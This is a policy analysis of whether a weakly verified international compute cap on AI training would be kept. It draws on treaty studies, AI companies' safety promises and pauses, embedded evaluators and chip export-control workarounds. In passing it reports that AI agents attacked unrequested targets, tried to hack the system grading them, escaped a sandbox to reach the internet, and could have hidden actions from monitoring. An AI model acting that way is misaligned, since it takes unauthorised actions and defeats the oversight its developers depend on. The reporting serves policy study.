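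Trade agreements may also have worked for reasons that would not apply to a compute cap. If one country raises a tariff, exporters notice within days and their government can raise its own tariffs in reply. The nearest equivalent in AI is to stop selling chips to the violator, but a government would first have to discover the forbidden run.

### The treaty against nuclear proliferation

Statisticians have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, more than any other arms agreement. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and requires all other members to have none. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

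The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu asked in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) how much of this restraint the treaty caused. They tried to allow for the fact that countries with little interest in nuclear weapons were more willing to join, and concluded that membership still made a country less likely to pursue them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two of their explanations. One is that the treaty helps countries learn what others are doing, which gives a government more to lose by cheating. The other is that domestic politics makes a government more likely to keep its promise.

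Other researchers have reached different conclusions. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 earlier statistical studies with varied results, and questions whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. Almost every country has joined, so few non-members are left for comparison. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons, but they may have stayed out because they wanted the weapons. South Africa joined in 1991, after it had dismantled its own bombs, so it would probably be a mistake to count its later restraint as an effect of the treaty.

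Comparing the years before and after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 doesn't help much either, because other factors could have slowed the spread of weapons without a treaty. American and Soviet allies had promises of protection, and the countries that sold nuclear equipment became more careful about their customers.

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a doubtful guide to a weakly verified compute cap. Members without nuclear weapons have to accept international inspectors. Iraq still ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors learned its size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty also had the support of the strongest countries, which kept their own weapons while discouraging others from building them, whereas a compute cap would require the strongest countries to restrain themselves. *Durable institution under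 fire?* adds that the treaty's record comes from decades when the world had two dominant powers and then one, and warns that China's rise and Russia's resurgence could weaken the treaty.

### From many countries to two

Governments can use these studies to judge which compliance records to distrust. If 100 countries signed a compute cap and only the United States and China had developers able to exceed it, the compliance rate would be 98% even if both cheated. That rate would be almost worthless for judging whether the cap changed what developers do, and it would be more informative to count the developers that had scaled back their planned training runs.

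The research also gives some reason to expect that governments would comply with a loose cap but struggle to comply with a tight one without penalties. It can't be used to estimate how likely a particular president is to approve a forbidden run. Averages over dozens of countries hide the effects of a single leader, election or quarrel, any of which could decide the fate of an agreement between two powers. The research also measures what governments do, while a compute cap would require governments to make a handful of companies comply.

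An average effect that looks large might also be too small for an agreement that needs both parties. On the lowest estimate that Simmons and Hopkins consider, a country that had gone a year without payment restrictions had a 24% chance of bringing them back if it had not accepted Article VIII, and 11% if it had. Suppose, purely for illustration, that those were the yearly chances of breaking a compute cap without and with a treaty, and that the two powers decided independently. The chance that both would keep within the cap for five years would be:

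without the treaty: 0.76^10 = about 6%

with the treaty: 0.89^10 = about 31%

The treaty would make five years of mutual restraint about five times as likely, but it would still probably fail. Also, when one IMF member restricts payments, the others can keep their promises with little harm to themselves. In a race between two AI powers, though, the first discovered breach would give the other power a strong reason to breach the treaty too.

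## How have AI developers treated the promises and thresholds they already have?

The treaty studies measured what governments did. AI developers have a short record of their own, mostly safety promises that nobody could enforce and responses to American export limits on chips. No developer has ever worked under an international compute cap, so this record is only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to one. But it does show what these companies do when keeping a promise conflicts with their interests, and how an industry responds to a numerical limit.

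### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House created no system for monitoring whether the companies kept the commitments.

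In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

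OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting the files that contain a trained model, where eleven scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps market them.

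A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything and it may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed what a company did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better before it signed.

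The promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to judge, because the companies agreed to publish a specific document by a deadline. Sixteen companies, and eventually 20, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out the dangers a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

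Only four companies had a framework in September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and 12 had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit deadline, so the deadline probably had some effect. But eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published nothing by late 2025. Only half of the 16 signatories without a framework in September 2024 had published one by then, even though anyone could check online which had not.

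The frameworks contained few commitments that outsiders could check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave all 12 low scores against 65 criteria. They found many commitments so vague that nobody could predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

A compute cap would be less vague, but outsiders couldn't check it by looking at a company's website.

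### Anthropic's promise to pause

The White House and Seoul commitments seldom required a company to give up anything it wanted. Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic would pause if its models became more capable than its protections could handle. It placed this limit on its own training without asking its rivals for anything in return.

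Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

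This reasoning fits the assurance game, in which a player holds back only if it expects the others to do the same. But a company that only wanted the income from its next model could have given the same explanation. Anthropic also knew about the competition when it made the promise, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months earlier. By 2026 Anthropic's models were far more capable, so the promise was probably more likely to require a pause and hurt the company.

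Anthropic did at least withdraw openly, as Japan did from the naval treaty. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded all AI companies' safety promises were worthless.

People were also confused about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pause unilaterally, and that this was Anthropic's fault. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If people who talked to the staff could misjudge the promise, a foreign government would probably have understood it no better.

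A compute cap would answer part of Kaplan's objection, because Anthropic's competitors would have made the same promise. But with weak verification, Anthropic couldn't be sure that the foreign ones were keeping it. Developers would also have to keep to the cap once it started to hold them back, which is when Anthropic abandoned its own limit.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, developers began to hold back for other reasons. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them.

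OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for several weeks it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

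In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI closed. It resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

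OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, an 11-day pause that left 100,000 chips idle would waste about $53 million. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since a model that escapes could damage the company's systems or expose it to lawsuits. Such a pause ends when the company thinks it has fixed the fault, whereas a compute cap would require developers to hold back for years, even when nothing had gone wrong.

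Outsiders could check very little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23. For those three weeks, a foreign government that relied on public announcements could have believed that OpenAI's training was still paused. If that government had paused its own developers in return, they would have lost three weeks of training while OpenAI continued.

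Two groups that test AI systems, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's next step looks more like restraint on principle. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). It will wait longer if those improvements are not good enough by then. Anthropic has also moved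 dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that no safety or security incident triggered the delay. It also quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, Amodei's company was restraining itself unilaterally by November, after saying in February that it made little sense to promise to do so.

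A six-week delay is still a small sacrifice compared with a compute cap. If the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, they grow by about 17% in six weeks, so Anthropic could make up the difference by using that much more computation. It also continued its smaller research runs and released two frontier models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Outsiders have only the company's word that it had planned to start in November, and large projects often slip for ordinary reasons.

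| Restraint | What prompted it | Who could check it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack | Mainly OpenAI | Over |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | Mainly OpenAI | Over since October 1 |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Customers, who could see it was not on sale | October release cancelled |
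| Anthropic's pause of riskier training environments | Concern about security and alignment | Mainly Anthropic | Announced in August as lasting several weeks |
| Delay of Anthropic's next model | Concern about security and alignment | Mainly Anthropic, perhaps its outside evaluators | Training due in January at the earliest |
| Outside evaluators | Public promises by both companies | The evaluators themselves | Working at Anthropic, agreements signed at OpenAI |
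| White House accord | An agreement with the president | Auditors that the companies choose | Main deadlines still ahead |

### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators because they had said they would. In his September essay, Amodei promised evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety rules. Some bank supervisors work inside banks in much the same way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, the White House accord encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

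Even these promises were partly a response to an accident. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI development.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise 33 days after making it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. The evaluators can't see customer data or privileged legal discussions, and they normally can't see the design of the models, because METR may also work for competitors.

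OpenAI took longer and promised less access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements it signed with METR and three other organisations on November 16. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

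Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of what Altman promised. He points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic has not given full employee-like access either, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

Still, both companies did more in about two months than many of the Seoul signatories did in 18. Competition for staff may have helped. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If Amodei is even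 partly right, restraint may sometimes help a developer recruit, even though it slows the developer down.

In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni also said former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. Such fear would make leaks less likely, and weak verification relies on leaks.

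Evaluators like these could help check a compute cap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that details of the company's computation and training can be too commercially sensitive to publish, but that evaluators can see sensitive information and publish their conclusions. In principle, an evaluator could confirm that no training run had exceeded the cap without revealing the size of any run. But China would then have to trust an American organisation that works at Anthropic's invitation.

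*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### Chips designed around a limit

Export controls show how companies respond to a precise limit backed by legal penalties. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the speed threshold and, at 600 gigabytes a second, just met the one for data exchange. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with its data exchange rate cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

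Both chips were legal, and both kept the computing speed that matters most for training. The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for data exchange and setting limits on computing performance and on performance per unit of chip area. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the new limits to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day".

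Nvidia responded to the stricter rule by designing another chip, the H20. It scored 2,368 on the government's measure of total performance, just below the threshold of 2,400 that applied to chips of its density. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's computing speed but could read data from memory faster, so it was poor for training but good for answering customers' questions. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that took 145 days on 100,000 H100s would take more than two and a half years on the same number of H20s, if both achieved the same share of their full speed. The stricter rule therefore restricted training much more than the earlier one had. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but agreed to allow sales again a few months later.

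Chinese developers also adapted to the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and limited how many servers each fragment of text had to pass through. Other developers stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, rented them in other countries or used chips made by Huawei. The controls still hurt developers, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

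Smugglers supplied some of the chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Its central estimate was 140,000, which would be more than enough for the 100,000-chip run if one developer had them all. The smuggling allegations that Epoch AI collected cover roughly twice that many chips by the end of 2025. American prosecutors said that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips after relabeling them with a fake company's name.

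Nvidia, which had a valuable business to lose, designed its chips to keep to the letter of the rules, while smugglers broke the same rules and hid their shipments. Well-known AI companies with assets in countries that enforced a compute cap might behave more like Nvidia. They would probably plan training runs just below the cap and look for useful computation that the rules did not count. A less visible developer, or one protected by its government, would have less reason to be so careful.

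### Do training runs stop just short of legal thresholds?

Developers who wanted to avoid the laws that apply above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP could keep their training runs slightly smaller. An outsider would then expect unusually many runs just below each threshold and unusually few just above it. Economists look for the same pattern in tax returns when a higher rate starts at a particular income.

The largest developers have not stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. But developers had little to gain by staying below it when they trained those models, because the EU's duties started only in August 2025. Better evidence comes from the EU's code of practice, which includes a chapter for developers of models that pose systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and they would have had little reason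 to do so if they planned to keep all their models below the threshold.

The threshold of 10^26 is harder to study. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 exceeded it by a factor of five, but xAI released the model after Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule and before California's law took effect in January 2026. A proper test would compare the sizes of training runs before and after that date, but the developers of this year's leading closed models have not published those sizes.

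Outside estimates can't easily replace the missing figures. If they fell within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time, as the seismic estimates of nuclear tests did, a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, would have about a 38% chance of appearing to exceed it. With errors that large, researchers couldn't detect a cluster of runs below the threshold unless they had a great many runs to compare.

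Developers also have little reason to stay below a reporting threshold, since they can cross it and still train the model. Nvidia kept its H20 chip below the US export-control threshold because exceeding it could have prevented the sale. A compute cap would give developers a similar reason to stay below it, so a lack of training runs clustered just below today's reporting thresholds would not show that developers would ignore a cap.

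### What developers say they would do if others were bound

Developers have repeatedly said that competition prevents them from slowing down. Amodei's September essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in July the leading companies signed the statement about competitive pressure quoted earlier. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide, provided the leading developers took part and could credibly show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

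Amodei's essay sets out three steps. Companies would first give evaluators access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He thinks coordination would give developers time for safety work while they kept their commercial advantage and the United States kept its lead.

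He has not offered to obey a compute cap. The September essay says pacing does not mean halting model training. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded AI could not be built safely. None of his five principles for legislation limits the size of a training run, although he would let the authorities block training that posed unacceptable risks. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined it, because his answer would show to what extent China is the real obstacle.

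Critics doubt the motives behind these statements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A leading developer might gain from limits that made it harder for others to catch up. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written books on algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

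The governments whose promises Amodei wants were not enthusiastic either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China, so Beijing would accept a limit while the United States kept its hardware advantage.

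Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how much difference it would make if other developers were bound too. When the company finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes the next generation more capable. Safety and security research can start immediately. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension. Anthropic is willing to wait two weeks alone and says it would accept a delay four to six times as long if its competitors had to wait too, though that claim has not been tested.

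Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, also welcomed Amodei's September proposal. But he said that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold what they developed. A compute cap would restrict the training that Musk expects to continue.

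## Would developers who obeyed a compute cap slow down?

Even if every developer obeyed the cap and every government knew it, developers would still have other ways to improve their models, because a model's abilities depend on more than the size of its training run. A compute cap would leave developers more alternatives than the naval treaty left navies, which could still build cruisers. How much developers slowed down would depend on how well those alternatives worked.

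### Legal ways to build a better model

A developer could train more efficiently each year, so that a run of the permitted size produced a more capable model. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting research. The numerical limits in the other three proposals with a cap don't affect these efficiency gains.

It could also train an existing model further. Developers do this to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the original training, though they cost far more to run.

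Scher and colleagues would apply their 10^23 FLOP limit on further training to every model that existed when the agreement began. They count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. Governments can't stop people from using the downloadable models, but they might stop large improvements to them. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for such improvements. Koopmanschap and Barten list no separate limit in the proposals of Al Ramiah or Aguirre.

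Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. This involves no training, so a cap on training runs doesn't apply, and Scher and colleagues explicitly let people keep running existing models. Miotti's and Aguirre's limits on hardware speed would make little difference, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, and a developer could spread the work over several legal clusters. But each further step in performance usually takes several times as much computation as the last.

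Finally, a developer could train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that the small model can then perform nearly as well as the larger one. Scher and colleagues define a training run as computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, so the computation the larger model used to write the answers would not count. Their inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, which might reveal where the answers came from. But distillation mostly helps weaker developers catch up, since the small model seldom performs much better than the larger one.

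### How quickly efficiency could undo a cut

If a cap forces a developer to make its runs smaller, the time it needs to get back to its old capability through efficiency alone is:

years to recover = log(size of the cut) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A threefold yearly gain would offset a tenfold cut in compute in log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. The last column of the table uses a 500-fold cut, which is the ratio of Grok 4's estimated training compute to the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

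| Yearly gain in efficiency | Recovery from a 10-fold cut | Recovery from a 500-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares this with a guess by Amodei of about fourfold and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a guess and a price are not measurements of training efficiency.

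Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a much wider range, from threefold to 60-fold a year. The 6-fold and 16-fold rows are points within that range. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and draws partly on a 2025 estimate by Scher, a colleague there. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

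These figures measure how fast developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached, which they can do partly by copying, for example through distillation. Under a cap, once developers had matched the best models from before the agreement, they would have no better models to copy, so the highest rates might not last.

A developer that needs two years to recover from a cap is still delayed by two years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective computation grows about 12-fold a year. With the size of runs fixed, only the efficiency gain would remain, so after two years the developer's effective computation would be 9 times its starting level instead of about 150 times.

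Capability tends to rise by about the same amount each time this combined figure doubles. On that assumption, progress would fall to log 3 ÷ log 12.3, or about 44% of its former pace. It would fall to about a third if efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year, and to about two thirds if it improved 16-fold. Further training and longer computation on each question would offset some of the slowdown. These estimates also assume that the cap would not slow efficiency gains.

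### Would better methods keep coming?

Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to think a compute cap would slow developers who obeyed it. They took a small modern language model, removed recent improvements from its design and training, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

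To explain the gap, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the larger runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of data contributed another 3.7, and the remaining improvements 2.6:

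352 × 3.7 × 2.6 = about 3,400

That works out at 2.1-fold a year. The first two factors account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger runs. If this is right, much of the apparent progress from many inventions came from just two, whose benefits grew as developers spent more on computation. A cap would stop that growth, although developers would keep whatever advantage the methods gave at the permitted size. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on computation "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

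The study's largest models had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models, so the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the experiments reported in the original papers. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, so the lowest proposed cap would have allowed a run 25,000 times larger.

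The count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything the closed companies did not publish. Experiments are also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend a typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow research. But the study's hypothetical limit covered all the computation a researcher used over some period, whereas the treaty proposals limit each run, so a developer could do a hundred experiments just below the limit.

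The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Researchers could invent the transformer with little compute, but they needed large runs to get most of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that is very promising at scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so developers under a cap might pass over some of the best ideas. They might also look harder for methods that suit small runs, as DeepSeek's engineers did when export controls limited their chips.

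Some of the gains may have little to do with model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with improvements in training data over about the same years. The data grew from about 9 billion fragments of text, taken from pages linked on Reddit, to far larger collections filtered by programs trained to predict which text would help. On one reading of their result, which they call naive, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Developers could continue most of that work under any of the proposed caps, because they can test a collection of text on small models.

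A cap would therefore probably slow efficiency gains without stopping them, and a lower cap would slow them more. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, developers could still test nearly every idea at a scale that only a few companies can afford today.

### Why some proposals restrict research

Scher and colleagues regard limits on research as regrettable but necessary. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the smallest cluster that authorities had to monitor would shrink by two-thirds each year, for example from 9,000 chips to 3,000 and then 1,000, until ordinary home computers became a concern.

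Progress can also jump. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at once. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a 60-fold saving, presumably from a different comparison. Someone might also find a different approach to AI that needs few chips. Barnett likewise thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

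The draft would monitor some sensitive research and ban the rest. These restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient chips, which would make a data centre easier to hide. In training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only approved techniques, and inspectors would check their code.

Research is much harder to check than the size of a training run. A run's computation can be measured, and a large run needs a large building. A few people with eight chips may be able to improve training methods, and officials have to judge whether an improvement serves general AI, a permitted use such as medical diagnosis, or both. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview. But they also estimate that millions of people have basic technical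 knowledge of AI, and they concede that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape notice.

Interviews would also reveal less as AI systems took over more of the research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI development much. By September 2026 Amodei was citing that acceleration as a reason to slow down. Most of the proposed caps would still let developers run existing models around the clock to work on better training methods.

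Limits on further training are harder to check because they are lower. At 40% of full speed, 100 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 29 days, and a cluster of that size fits in a shipping container. Miotti's licence for improvements doesn't depend on a low compute limit, but a foreign government can't judge whether a model has improved if it has never seen the model.

### What happens to the spare chips

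A cap on run size doesn't limit how many chips a developer owns. Few of those chips would sit idle, but the developer could use all of them for a run above the cap if the agreement failed.

A legal build-up of chips could shorten breakout time. Google's Omaha site would take about 145 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP today, but 32 days with the chips Epoch projects for 2028. If that run won the decisive prize in the earlier example, a rival with one chance a month to notice it would have one chance instead of about five. The detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from about 26% a month to 78%, even though nobody had broken the agreement. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance.

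Scher and colleagues would therefore let the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses. They also considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because they judged that the benefits of running today's models outweighed the loss of warning time.

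Checking a limit on chip stocks requires counting small collections as well as large ones, because a state could later combine them. The draft would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. According to the draft, clusters of fewer than 100 chips would probably be hard to find. But because so few factories make these chips, outsiders may find it easier to estimate how many a country is adding than to learn the size of any training run on them.

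### What developers would do differently

The clearest change would be in the largest runs, which developers would probably plan to fall just under the cap, as Nvidia designed its chips to fall just under the export limits. They would probably also keep records to prove it. They would have to declare figures that most now keep secret. They might also publish less about their methods, because efficiency would become one of the main ways to beat competitors bound by the same cap.

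Developers who obeyed a cap would have little reason to hire fewer researchers, buy fewer chips or stop trying to build more capable systems. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a company that had planned one run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP could instead do five runs just below the cap, each for a different purpose, and combine the results in its products. It would use the same data centre for the same number of months, so satellite images would not reveal the change.

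## Is a weakly verified limit better than none, and which kind would work best?

If the United States and China won't accept inspectors, they can either agree to a limit they can barely verify or have no limit. Which is better depends largely on what would happen if one side cheated and the other didn't notice, and AI policy advisers disagree about that.

### The case for refusing

David Sacks, who chairs Donald Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks a limit would be foolish and that the United States would be handing the race to China. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

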